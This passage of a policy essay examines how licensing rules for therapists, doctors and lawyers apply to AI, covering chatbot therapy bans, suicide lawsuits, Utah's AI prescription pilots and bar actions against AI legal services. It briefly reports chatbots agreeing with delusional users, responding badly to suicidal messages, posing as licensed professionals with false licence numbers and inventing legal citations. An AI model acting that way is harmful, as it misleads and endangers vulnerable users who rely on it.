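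Colorado and Rhode Island have both kinds of law, so legislators there evidently did not think one made the other unnecessary. A crisis procedure applies when a user mentions suicide, so it does not protect someone from months of bad therapy.

### Deaths, lawsuits and crisis tests

The best-known evidence of harm comes from lawsuits. In October 2024 the mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, sued the maker of Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. She argued that her son had become dependent on one of the characters before he killed himself. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's replies to his messages about suicide. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) describes a Colorado girl who began using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year.

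Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several such cases, including the Setzer family's, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused those deaths. Causation is hard to establish because teenagers in distress may be more likely to confide in a chatbot. But the conversations quoted in the lawsuits are alarming even if the chatbot did not cause the deaths. A legislator who read them could want a new law without any lobbying from therapists.

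The Setzer and Raine deaths are a stronger argument for crisis procedures and protections for minors than for bans on AI therapy. The cases involved a companion service and a general chatbot, neither sold as therapy, so a ban might have changed nothing for either boy. Some characters on Character.AI did present themselves as therapists, however, and the bans fit that problem better.

*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore and colleagues, 2025) tested how chatbots respond to short messages, written by the researchers, that hinted at suicidal plans, delusions and other serious symptoms. In one, a user who had just lost a job asked which bridges in New York were over 25 metres tall. Sixteen human therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time. General-purpose models responded inappropriately about a fifth of the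 time, and commercial therapy bots did so more often.

McBain and colleagues (2025, *Psychiatric Services*) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. None directly answered the questions clinicians rated most dangerous, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered those rated safest. The chatbots were inconsistent on questions in between.

Both tests used models that companies have since replaced. Mengesha and colleagues' rough estimates suggest that chatbots responded badly less often in 2025 than in 2024. But tests that send one message at a time may make chatbots look safer than they are. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken over a long conversation, and lonely people are likely to have long conversations with chatbots.

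### What trials of therapy chatbots found

Crisis tests measure one kind of failure, but a trial can show whether users get better. Heinz and colleagues (2025) ran the first randomised trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot, published in *NEJM AI*. They recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, 106 used Therabot, which the researchers had trained on examples of good therapy, while the other 104 stayed on a waiting list. The table shows the average change in symptom scores after four weeks.

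| Symptoms | Therabot | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | −6.13 | −2.63 |
| Anxiety | −2.32 | −0.13 |
| Eating and weight concerns | −9.83 | −1.66 |

The scales differ, so only the two columns are comparable. The improvements were large for a mental health treatment, and users reported a bond with Therabot about as strong as clients usually report with a human therapist. But staff read the messages and stepped in 15 times because a participant might be in danger and 13 times to correct a bad answer, such as medical advice. The trial is therefore good evidence for a carefully built chatbot that staff monitor, but much weaker evidence for an unmonitored app.

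Earlier trials also found a benefit. Li and colleagues (2023), in *npj Digital Medicine*, combined 15 randomised trials of AI chatbots, most of them older and simpler than Therabot. Depression scores fell by about 0.64 standard deviations more with a chatbot than without one, but users' overall well-being did not improve significantly.

Comparing a chatbot with a waiting list is right for people who would otherwise get no help, but it does not show how the chatbot compares with a therapist. Many people are in that position. In 2024 the federal government counted about 122 million Americans living in areas short of mental health professionals. For them the alternative to a chatbot is often no treatment, and a ban could do harm that never appears in an incident database.

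The evidence therefore supports strict conditions more clearly than a complete ban. A legislature could require a trial like Therabot's, human monitoring and a way to reach emergency help, but Illinois law provides no way for an AI therapy product to gain approval by meeting such conditions.

### The therapists' case, and their part in the laws

Therapists have a safety case even if chatbots are no worse than they are on average. A therapist who thinks a client is about to hurt someone may have a legal duty to warn the victim, and therapists must report most cases of suspected child abuse. Clients can complain to a licensing board, which can end a therapist's career. A user who gets dangerous advice from a chatbot may be able to complain only to the company. Commercial chatbots also tend to agree with their users, while good therapy often involves challenging what a client believes. Someone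 with delusions may feel better after talking to a chatbot that agrees with them, and may rate it highly, while becoming more ill.

Clients are poorly placed to judge any of this, especially when they are unwell. If the app also keeps them from seeing a professional, the harm may take months to appear. These are good reasons to regulate an app before anyone has measured the harm it does, although the European Commission decided to monitor similar products first.

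In early 2025, the American Psychological Association asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate chatbots that posed as therapists. It did not ask for a law like Illinois's. The association has said it can imagine a useful role for AI tools that are based on psychological research, developed with clinicians and properly tested. A group that only wanted to keep out competitors would have little reason to say when it would accept them.

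In Illinois the evidence of professional involvement is more direct. Representative Bob Morgan sponsored the bill, and the Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers backed it publicly. In its press release, the state agency quoted the chapter's legislative director in support and listed protecting providers' jobs among the law's benefits. Many social workers practise as therapists, so they had income at stake.

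This shows that an organised profession wanted the law and that officials welcomed its effect on jobs. It does not show that the chapter wrote the ban on AI communicating with clients, or that legislators would have voted differently without the chapter's support. The claim that the social workers cared more about fees than about clients is an inference from their interests. The bill's drafts and the witnesses' position forms would be better evidence, particularly if they showed who asked for the law to require a licensed person when a trained one might have been enough.

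Technology companies have also lobbied over chatbots, and McQue reports that they have been trying to write the states' safety rules to exempt some of their main products. The industry reported to have helped draft the chatbot laws is therefore the one those laws regulate. Google and OpenAI may also have little to lose from a therapy ban that leaves general chatbots alone. The ban most affects small companies that openly call their product therapy, test it as therapy and would have to stop selling it.

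### How Utah's prescribing pilots work

Utah took a different approach to reserved tasks. In 2024 it created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can relax a rule for one company for a limited time while the state watches the results. The head of the agency that regulates the industry has to agree, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

In December 2024 it signed one of its early agreements, a mental health contract with ElizaChat, a wellness app for teenagers. If the app has a conversation that requires a therapist's licence, the company has 30 days to fix the problem, according to Digital Policy Alert. In Illinois the same mistake could lead to a fine.

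Utah's prescribing pilots began in January 2026 with a company called Doctronic, as the Utah Department of Commerce announced in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The contract lasts 12 months. The state will not enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic while the company keeps to the contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a paper from Stanford University.

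ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) describes how Doctronic renews prescriptions. A patient proves their identity online and answers a chatbot's questions about their medicines and health. The system checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it renews the prescription and sends it to a local pharmacy. Otherwise, it passes the patient to one of Doctronic's doctors.

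The system covers about 190 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control. It may not start a patient on a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. Doctronic also left out injectable drugs as a precaution. A renewal costs the patient $4, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a note by the law firm Dinsmore.

Three more pilots followed, with Legion Health, Nolla Health and August AI (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026). Legion handles refills. In October 2026 the state added initial prescriptions for acne, which Nolla handles, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). Nolla's system can choose only from a short list of creams and other skin treatments, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

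Doctors check a falling share of the decisions as each pilot goes on:

| Pilot | Before the prescription goes out | Soon afterwards | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewals | First 250 | Next 1,000 | Random sample |
| Legion Health, refills | First 250, with over 98% agreement | Next 1,000, with over 99% agreement | Monthly random sample |
| Nolla Health, new acne prescriptions | First 100 | Up to the 500th | Weekly sample |

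The Doctronic numbers come from Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. According to Dinsmore, the 250 figure applies separately to each class of drug, which would mean far more checking.

This review requirement is designed to shrink, which matters commercially because at $120 an hour, two minutes of a doctor's time would use up the whole $4 charge. The requirement also fits the hazard explanation reasonably well, since Nolla needs fewer checks than the other two and a badly chosen acne cream is usually less dangerous than a badly chosen psychiatric drug.

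However, the stages cannot rule out rare harm. If doctors checked 1,250 renewals and found no dangerous ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.24%, at 95% confidence. At 100,000 renewals a year, that would be up to about 240 dangerous ones. Whether this is acceptable depends on how many dangerous renewals doctors approve, which nobody in the dispute has reported.

### The doctors' objections

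On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter: eight physicians and three physician assistants. They wrote that every refill requires a clinician to reconsider the dose, side effects, interactions with other drugs and whether the medicine still works. A patient who keeps renewing without that assessment could stay on the wrong treatment for years. They also complained that they had learned of the pilot only after it had started, and warned against letting "AI or other financial motivations" override patient safety.

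The state refused the next day. Officials replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) that a licensed physician was still approving every renewal, so the programme already met the normal standard of care. They said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that the state had no financial interest in the result. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory. ABC News reports that the five AI specialists who oversee the programme include no doctors, which lends some support to the board's complaint that it was left out.

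Two months later, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine specialists and medical students, made the fullest version of the medical case in a letter to the board. It wrote that a refill request may be when a doctor notices that a patient is getting worse or needs a blood test. It added that wrongly stopping a drug can also hurt the patient. It also argued that agreement between the AI and a reviewer is poor proof of safety, because both may miss the same thing. The college wanted independent, peer-reviewed studies with varied patients in ordinary clinics, a record of near misses as well as injuries, and clear responsibility for errors. These requests are reasonable, and any company confident in its product could meet most of them.

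Two parts of the letter are harder to assess. The college warned of "automation bias", clinicians' tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too much. That danger is real, but it also weakens the case for having a doctor sign off, since a doctor who approves whatever the computer recommends adds cost without much safety. The college also opposed autonomous renewals until there was both good evidence and "appropriate physician oversight". Utah already plans such oversight if the phrase means checking samples, but if it means approving each renewal, no amount of evidence would be enough for the college to accept autonomous renewals.

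Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group with no fees to protect, also called for a suspension in a letter backing the board's request. The simpler reading is that some people outside the profession found the doctors' argument convincing, although this could also be described as a bootlegger-and-Baptist alliance.

Doctronic's founders replied that "the status quo is the biggest risk", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI*. They say 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. One founder attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription, but he includes people who cannot afford the drug, and an AI renewal does little for them. The company also cites average waits of about 26 days for an appointment, according to Medical Economics (2026). That figure is for new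 patients in large cities, whereas someone asking for a renewal usually already has a prescriber, though that prescriber may be hard to reach.

Critics of the pilot could fairly ask how an AI can judge a renewal without the patient's full medical record. On this point, the state has looked at the human baseline more carefully. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) sets out the advantages of having the record, then compares the information available to the AI with what clinicians across the country normally have when they renew a prescription. This is the right comparison, because a doctor at an urgent-care clinic may know little about a patient beyond what the patient says.

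### The first results

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published a short update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Where the AI and a doctor disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk to the patient as "minor-to-moderate" or lower. An outside team that tried to trick the system found weaknesses, but officials thought these were unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot benefited patients.

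Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes figures for the first five months, released in May. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information for the rest, which went to a second doctor. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought the renewal appropriate. The system sent the other 28% of requests to a doctor, and reviewers thought it had been too cautious in 31% of these.

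At those rates, the AI would recommend renewal for about 720 of every 1,000 requests. The first doctor would question about 65 of those recommendations, and for about 22, neither doctor would approve renewal based on the information the AI had gathered. Of the 280 requests the AI would pass to a doctor, about 87 probably would not need one.

These results are encouraging but modest. Both 91% and 97% fall short of the 98% threshold that the state set for Legion, although Legion's refills are for different patients and the two pilots may define agreement differently. Before launch, Doctronic had reported a 99.2% match with physicians in 500 urgent-care cases, according to Deseret News (2026), so the company's early test was a poor guide to performance on renewals. The reviewing physicians in Utah also worked for Doctronic. The state has started an independent review, which should be more reliable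 than the company's figures. For now, the evidence does not yet support unsupervised renewals, as the doctors argue, but it also gives little reason to stop supervised ones, as the state maintains.

Relations have since improved. By August the office had formed a working group with the medical board, according to Fierce Healthcare.

### What the American Medical Association wants

The American Medical Association (AMA) has been working on a national position during the same months. At its annual meeting in June 2026, its delegates adopted policies under which AI should be, in the AMA's words, "an assistive tool—not an autonomous decision-maker", with physicians overseeing any use in patient care. The AMA argues that AI cannot replace a physician's judgement and that patients need to know who is accountable. One resolution asked for auditable data on safety and efficacy. It also told the association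 to study how licensing AI would affect "the profession and the physician-patient relationship", according to *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026). That phrase puts the profession first, but a professional association would be expected to ask how licensing AI affects its profession.

A proposal for the same meeting, AMA (2026), went further. The association's section for doctors in private practice asked it to write model legislation declaring that AI may not substitute for a physician in prescribing. The section also wanted a model law to stop the national federation of medical boards from making independent AI licences possible. The proposal cites a report that Doctronic had raised $20 million. The section's request for the strictest rule is consistent with Fooken and colleagues' model, because doctors who own their practices lose income directly when a patient stops paying for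 visits.

In October the AMA published a framework for AI agents under which AI "must earn clinical authority through evidence" (Bruce, 2026, *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*). In November it announced a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician (AMA, *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*). The two positions are consistent only if AI can gain clinical authority without a licence.

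The AMA seems to prefer regulation through the FDA. It calls for "risk-based oversight" of generative AI, which it says would protect patients while supporting responsible innovation. It also distinguishes AI as a tool from the practice of medicine. If an AI system is a tool, the FDA can test it and a doctor remains responsible for using it. Doctronic's executives instead consider their system part of medical practice, which states regulate. In that case Utah's permission might be enough, and ABC News reports that the executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. Each side has chosen the legal category that suits it, but the AMA's would produce more evidence about safety.

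The AMA also wants physicians to be "full partners" in writing rules and setting standards. In its statement on federal policy, it argues that clinicians are uniquely qualified to judge whether a tool suits a given condition and meets the standard of care. This is largely true of clinical questions, but less true of how many reviews the public should pay for, because the clinicians with the expertise also receive the fees.

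In the AMA's 2026 survey, 81% of physicians said they used AI at work, about double the share in 2023, according to JUCM's *AMA Doubles Down on Limits For Artificial Intelligence*. Doctors welcome AI that assists them but resist AI that acts alone, much as the radiologists did in 2020. Concern for safety and concern for income would both lead them to this position.

### Influence on both sides of the prescribing dispute

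Doctors' attempts to influence Utah are unusually well documented because the board and the American College of Physicians made their requests in public letters. So far those attempts have mostly failed. The state continued the pilot and then approved three more, though the doctors did gain a working group. The AMA has far greater resources and spent over $20 million on federal lobbying in 2024, but that total covers every subject from Medicare fees to tobacco and is not evidence about Utah.

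The doctors' financial motive is an inference, and it is less obvious than it looks. The state describes renewals as a large part of the routine administrative work in health care, and a practice often earns nothing for approving one without a visit. In Fooken and colleagues' terms, the margin on such a review may be zero or negative, so doctors should be glad to give up the work. They have a financial reason to object if the renewal would have required a paid appointment, or if they expect AI to move on from renewals to the rest of their work. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz does expect AI to move on, and told the Associated Press that it could take over ordering and analysing tests, so that each doctor could manage thousands more patients.

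Hospitals have behaved differently. Bruce reports that Intermountain and University of Utah Health, two of the state's main health systems, have signed on to the pilots. McMichael found a similar split between hospitals and physicians over nurse practitioners. A health system with salaried doctors can keep much of the money it saves when software does their routine work.

The companies also have organised allies. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services, according to ABC News. The Cicero Institute, a think tank in Texas, promotes a model bill for states that want to open medical practice to AI. Model bills are a direct form of influence, because a legislator can introduce one almost unchanged. The venture capitalist Joe Lonsdale, whose firm invests in health-care and technology companies, founded the institute. It is fair to infer that investors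 like him could gain from such laws and that doctors could lose, but these interests do not show that either side's argument is wrong.

A licence for AI could be strict or loose. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that is not human. He and other experts do not oppose AI prescribing, but want it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. Such a licence would be closer to the midwifery laws, which let anyone who met the standard keep working, than to the AMA's refusal to license AI or a bill that required little testing.

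## Bar associations and AI legal advice

Lawyers' associations can often act without a new law or a friendly regulator, because American states and Israel, among others, forbid practising law without a licence. Utah's doctors, by contrast, had to ask the state to stop an AI system that officials had already approved. The rules against the *unauthorised practice of law* predate AI and apply to software without mentioning it. They also restrict legal advice itself, unlike the "legal services" entry in Colorado's first AI law.

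### What the rule forbids and who enforces it

American states have never agreed on what counts as practising law. Rhode and Ricca's *Protecting the Profession or the Public?* (2014) found that some states don't define it at all, while others define it as what lawyers do. Most definitions cover legal advice, representing someone else and preparing legal documents. For example, a form-filling service is allowed to type up a customer's divorce papers, but not to tell the customer where to file them or to correct an obvious mistake.

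State supreme courts claim the power to regulate legal practice and can punish violations as contempt of court. Most states also make unauthorised practice a minor crime. Depending on the state, the enforcer may be a bar association, a court commission, the attorney general or a local prosecutor. Where a bar association enforces the rules, lawyers help decide which of their competitors to pursue.

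The modern campaign against unlicensed legal practice began around 1900 and was most successful between 1920 and 1960, according to *The Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2018), an article first published in 1980. Software became a target in the 1990s, when a federal court in Texas ruled that a company's legal document program amounted to unlicensed practice. The state legislature then exempted such products. A later Missouri case against LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, ended in a settlement that let the service continue.

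### Who complains, and how often anyone shows harm

In 2013 Rhode and Ricca surveyed the officials who enforce these rules and got answers from 42 states and the District of Columbia. Not everyone answered every question.

| What officials reported | Share |
|---|---|
| At most half of complaints came from clients or other consumers | 74% |
| More than half of complaints came from lawyers | 42% |
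| Unauthorised practice threatens the public | 84% |
| Unauthorised practice threatens lawyers | 78% |
| Could not recall a serious injury in the past year | 69% |

Almost all the officials who recalled an injury mentioned immigration fraud, typically cases in which someone paid a lot of money and got nothing for it. Yet only 3% of the 103 court decisions that Rhode and Ricca reviewed concerned immigration, while 39% concerned filing papers with a court or agency and 30% concerned help with documents. The decisions may understate how much attention immigration fraud gets, because prosecutors may charge it as theft instead or settle cases quietly.

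Injured clients used to prompt even less of the enforcement. In 1979, 2% of 1,188 inquiries, investigations and complaints came from a customer and involved a specific injury. By 2013, 71% of offices said that at least a quarter of their complaints came from customers.

A lawyer's complaint may still be about real harm. Lawyers see botched documents when clients bring them in to be fixed, and a client may never learn that the advice was bad. But the ethics counsel of Virginia's bar said the bar had been unable to prove that non-lawyers caused any harm in routine document preparation. The bar still considered LegalZoom's service illegal.

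A Minnesota official said that licensing and supervising non-lawyers would be a major undertaking, so the state had taken the simpler course of prohibiting them. This explanation has little to do with either safety or income, and it is similar to Yandle's point that regulators prefer rules that are easy to administer.

The survey relied on officials' memories and estimates, and it took place about a decade before chatbots began answering legal questions. It is useful for judging how bar associations choose their targets, but not for judging how dangerous AI advice is.

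### A traffic-fine service in Israel

In June 2026 the Israel Bar Association's Committee for the Defense of the Profession threatened to seek a court injunction against LoFrayer, a new website that helps drivers appeal parking and traffic tickets, unless it shut down within three days. A driver scans the ticket and answers a chatbot's questions, and the system writes an appeal using a database of grounds for appeal and court rulings. LoFrayer charges 35 shekels to submit the appeal, but nothing if the driver submits it, according to Globes' *Lawyers threaten startup offering AI parking ticket appeals*.

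The committee's chair, Yosef Weitzman, said that only lawyers may give legal advice and that LoFrayer was selling it. He said a lawyer in the field had complained to him that the site was telling people to pay it instead of consulting a lawyer. He did not cite any driver the service had harmed. The founder, David Popovich, replied that nobody pays a lawyer to contest a 250-shekel ticket.

Popovich is probably right about the cheapest tickets. If a successful appeal saves 250 shekels, paying 35 is worth it if it raises the chance of success by more than 14 percentage points. A driver who paid a lawyer 500 shekels would lose money even if the appeal were certain to succeed. For these drivers, the 35-shekel option should be compared with an appeal they write themselves, or with no appeal.

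Lawyers do have clients in more serious traffic cases, where penalty points can threaten a driver's licence. But about 95% of Israeli drivers who go to court over their points get a plea bargain that cancels the points, whoever represents them. A lawyer may still get a driver a better result in other respects.

Popovich also asked why the bar association did not sue Google over its general chatbot, Gemini. Weitzman said that using Gemini was like asking a neighbour for advice, whereas LoFrayer was acting as an alternative to a lawyer. The distinction has some basis in risk, since people may trust a specialised service more and check its work less. But a tool built on traffic rulings could also be more accurate than a general chatbot, and closing it would leave drivers with the general chatbot. OpenAI's usage policy has a similar effect, since it requires a lawyer to be involved when a start-up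 gives legal advice but not when ChatGPT does.

### DoNotPay and the Federal Trade Commission

The American company DoNotPay, which called its service "the world's first robot lawyer", faced both bar officials and a consumer regulator. In January 2023 its founder, Joshua Browder, planned to have AI argue a traffic case before a judge in February. He dropped the plan after what he described as threats from state bar prosecutors, including a possible six months in jail. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *The Rise of the Robot Lawyer*, the company also retreated from products such as divorce agreements.

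The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, brought a different case in September 2024. It alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot worked as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. The company had claimed that it could find legal violations on a small business's website using only the customer's email address.

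DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, as ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises* reported. The FTC's final order, approved 5–0 in January 2025, required the company to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also bars the company from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

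Two advocacy groups wanted the FTC's order against DoNotPay to require more. One asked for clear warnings that the advice might be wrong, and the other asked for audits before and after release. The FTC replied in *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc* (2025), a set of letters to people who had commented on the order, that requiring evidence for any claim was enough.

A company that tested its software against lawyers and got good results could meet the conditions in the FTC's order, but it might still break the kind of state unauthorised-practice rule behind the bar officials' threat. The FTC's allegations are more persuasive than a complaint from competing lawyers would be, because the FTC has no fees to protect. However, it charged DoNotPay with making unsupported claims, so it did not have to establish how often the advice was wrong or how many customers it hurt.

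### New York's chatbot bill

A bill in New York would add an AI-specific rule to the state's licensing laws. The first Assembly version, in the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A6545A* (2025), covered medical advice, psychological advice, and work reserved for professions licensed under the state's education law. That law doesn't license lawyers, but the sponsors later added legal practice to the bill.

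By early 2026 the Senate version of the bill barred chatbots from giving any "substantive" response that would count as unauthorised practice if a person gave it, and allowed users to sue for damages. It left committee by 6–0, according to StateScoop.

The New York State Bar Association's *Memorandum in Support* (2026) backs the bill, but represents only the views of the association's committee on AI. The committee thought the bill covered too many professions, including interior design. It wanted legislators to go profession by profession, starting where public health, safety or constitutional rights were most at stake, and noted that other states had often begun with mental health. If the committee's only aim had been to protect lawyers' fees, it could have asked legislators to start with law. Still, the bill it supported would have stopped chatbots from doing some of lawyers' work.

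Business groups opposed that text. The Consumer Technology Association's *Memorandum in Opposition* (2026) warned that the text could stop a chatbot from summarising a clause in a lease or explaining a lab result. The Business Council of New York State, in *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)*, asked legislators to ban only chatbots that claim or imply that they are licensed professionals.

That was close to what the Senate sponsor said she wanted. Gonzalez (2026) wrote in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* that people could still ask chatbots for advice as long as the chatbots did not pose as professionals. She cited cases of chatbots giving users false medical licence numbers.

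In May 2026 the sponsors rewrote the bill to match. The current text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), forbids companies from knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a licensed professional in a way that would break the licensing laws if a person did it. Users can no longer sue under the bill, and only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Business groups did not get everything they asked for, since telling users that they are talking to AI still doesn't protect a company whose chatbot impersonates a lawyer.

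The bill has not passed. The Assembly version reached its third reading on 1 June 2026, and the Senate sent its version to the Rules Committee on 5 June, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263*. If neither moves before the session ends this year, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill. The rewrite suggests that the technology industry had at least as much influence on this bill as lawyers did, although the sponsor's stated aim could also explain the change.

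### How often legal AI gets the law wrong

The strongest safety argument for these restrictions is that AI makes legal mistakes that clients can't spot. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put about 200 legal questions to research tools sold to lawyers. Lexis+ AI gave false or unsupported information about 17% of the time, Westlaw's tool about 33%, and GPT-4, a general model, 43%. The researchers ran these tests in 2024, and companies have since replaced the models.

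The error rate of AI legal tools can be compared with that of lawyers. In October 2025 Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, gave about 200 research questions to four AI products and to lawyers working without generative AI. The products scored 74–78% overall, and the lawyers 69%. The test included only companies that agreed to take part, so those with weaker products may have declined.

Both tests used well-formed questions. A tenant who asks a chatbot for help may leave out the date on the eviction notice, and a lawyer would know to ask for it. Accuracy on research questions may therefore overstate how well a chatbot would advise that tenant.

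Invented citations are the most visible legal mistakes, and lawyers make them too. In May 2025 Israel's Supreme Court fined an unrepresented litigant 500 shekels for citing cases that did not exist, the Israeli law firm Barnea Jaffa Lande reports. The court later ordered the city of Ramat Gan to pay 30,000 shekels after the city used invented sources in a dispute over a disabled child's school transport, according to the same firm's *Have You Been Using AI Without Verifying?* California's state bar has brought a disciplinary case against a lawyer over citations that AI allegedly made up, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Doubts AI Citation Case Fits Diversion Program*.

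Licensed lawyers evidently don't always check their sources. But they are easier to punish than unlicensed users, since they can lose the right to practise as well as be fined. Like press reports of incidents, these cases are a poor measure of how often AI errs, because bad advice may never reach a judge.

### People who have no lawyer

Most people with a legal problem and little money cannot choose a lawyer instead of a chatbot. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or not enough for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. Many now use AI. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in over 18% of filings by people representing themselves.

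No large trial has shown whether these people do better with AI than without it. Earlier experiments with human lawyers show that the benefit can depend on the type of case. Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy (2013) randomly offered some Massachusetts tenants facing eviction a lawyer for the whole case, while others got only limited help, such as with forms. About two thirds of the tenants offered a lawyer kept their homes, compared with one third of the others. But in another experiment, on unemployment benefits, the offer of free representation made no clear difference to whether people won.

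Chatbot advice is more like the limited help than a lawyer who handles the whole case. The eviction trial is therefore a good reason for tenants to prefer a lawyer if they can get one, but a much weaker reason for the state to take chatbots away from tenants who can't.

The baseline is different again for the opposing party. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability insurance claim, and her lawyer told her she could not reopen it. According to the insurer, Nippon Life, she then pursued the case anyway with ChatGPT's help. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* says that Nippon successfully defended itself against two frivolous lawsuits.

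Nippon sued OpenAI in March 2026 for practising law without a licence, seeking $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI hit with lawsuit claiming ChatGPT acted as an unlicensed lawyer*. The case was still pending in October. Kalish points out that since 1917 Illinois has had a law against corporations practising law, but Nippon sued under an older one aimed at unlicensed individuals.

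The harm Nippon alleges fell on a ChatGPT user's opponent, so a regulator who counted only users' complaints would miss it. Easier filing also burdens courts, but that burden is hard to separate from the benefit of letting people bring valid claims they could not have brought before. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that people want AI legal help because the legal system fails them, and also faults OpenAI for meeting that demand with an unsafe product. It treats the case as one of product liability, so the central question would be whether OpenAI designed ChatGPT safely, not whether ChatGPT has a licence.

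### Confidentiality, accountability and insurance

Bar associations have safety arguments, such as confidentiality, that do not depend on error rates. Lawyers must keep their clients' secrets, and courts generally can't force them to reveal what a client said when seeking legal advice. A chatbot company may store the same conversation, and an opposing party may be able to obtain it. The risk could be serious for someone accused of a crime but is slight for someone contesting a parking ticket.

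This concern also applies to lawyers' own tools. The Israel Bar Association warned in a May 2024 opinion that lawyers who used AI could leak clients' information, according to DataGuidance's *Israel*. Legislators could address the problem by limiting what companies may store, without requiring a lawyer's involvement.

Lawyers' accountability is harder to replace because their clients, like those of therapists, can complain to a licensing body and sue for negligence. The Israeli association argues that algorithms cannot provide the oversight, ethical compliance and insurance that legal services need, according to Spokes Wiki's *LoFrayer vs. the Israel Bar Association*, a weaker source than the news reports. LoFrayer's lawyer called the association a "closed guild".

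The insurance argument is weaker in the United States, where only Oregon and Idaho required lawyers in private practice to carry malpractice insurance as of 2025. A state worried about uninsured advice could require AI companies to buy insurance, but it would then have to explain why it did not require the same of lawyers.

A state could also certify people for only part of the work. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, suggests narrower credentials for particular uses of AI, or credentials that make the holder strictly liable for any AI output they sign. A narrower credential could let someone supervise software for traffic appeals without training for years to handle murder trials. Strict liability would make supervisors pay for harmful mistakes even if they had not been careless, so it could raise prices.

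Bar associations have so far focused mainly on rules for lawyers who use AI. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved in October, cover subjects such as checking AI's work, getting clients' consent and setting fees. A New York City Bar committee wrote that AI can assist legal work but "cannot substitute for professional legal judgment", according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. The American Medical Association takes much the same view of AI in medicine.

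Florida's bar may go further. *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) reports on a proposed advisory opinion that AI agents should never take depositions (sworn interviews of witnesses) or negotiate claims. Like Illinois's limits on therapists, this could protect clients from careless delegation, but it would stop a lawyer from undercutting other lawyers by using agents to negotiate 50 small claims at once. European lawyers, by contrast, told the Commission that none of their uses of AI should be high-risk.

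### Looser rules in Utah and Arizona

Utah is one of two states that have tried letting people other than lawyers provide legal services. In 2020 its Supreme Court opened a "sandbox", a supervised programme in which companies can offer services that the usual rules would forbid. Shamgar Center's *AI for Justice* (2023) describes it as a kind of laboratory for testing legal services by non-lawyers. Participants report regularly on their services and complaints, and those with riskier services face closer supervision. The sandbox is separate from the state office that runs the prescribing pilots.

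In 2021, Arizona changed its permanent rules to let non-lawyers own law firms. It also created a licence that allows legal paraprofessionals to advise clients and appear in court in certain kinds of case, but software cannot qualify for it.

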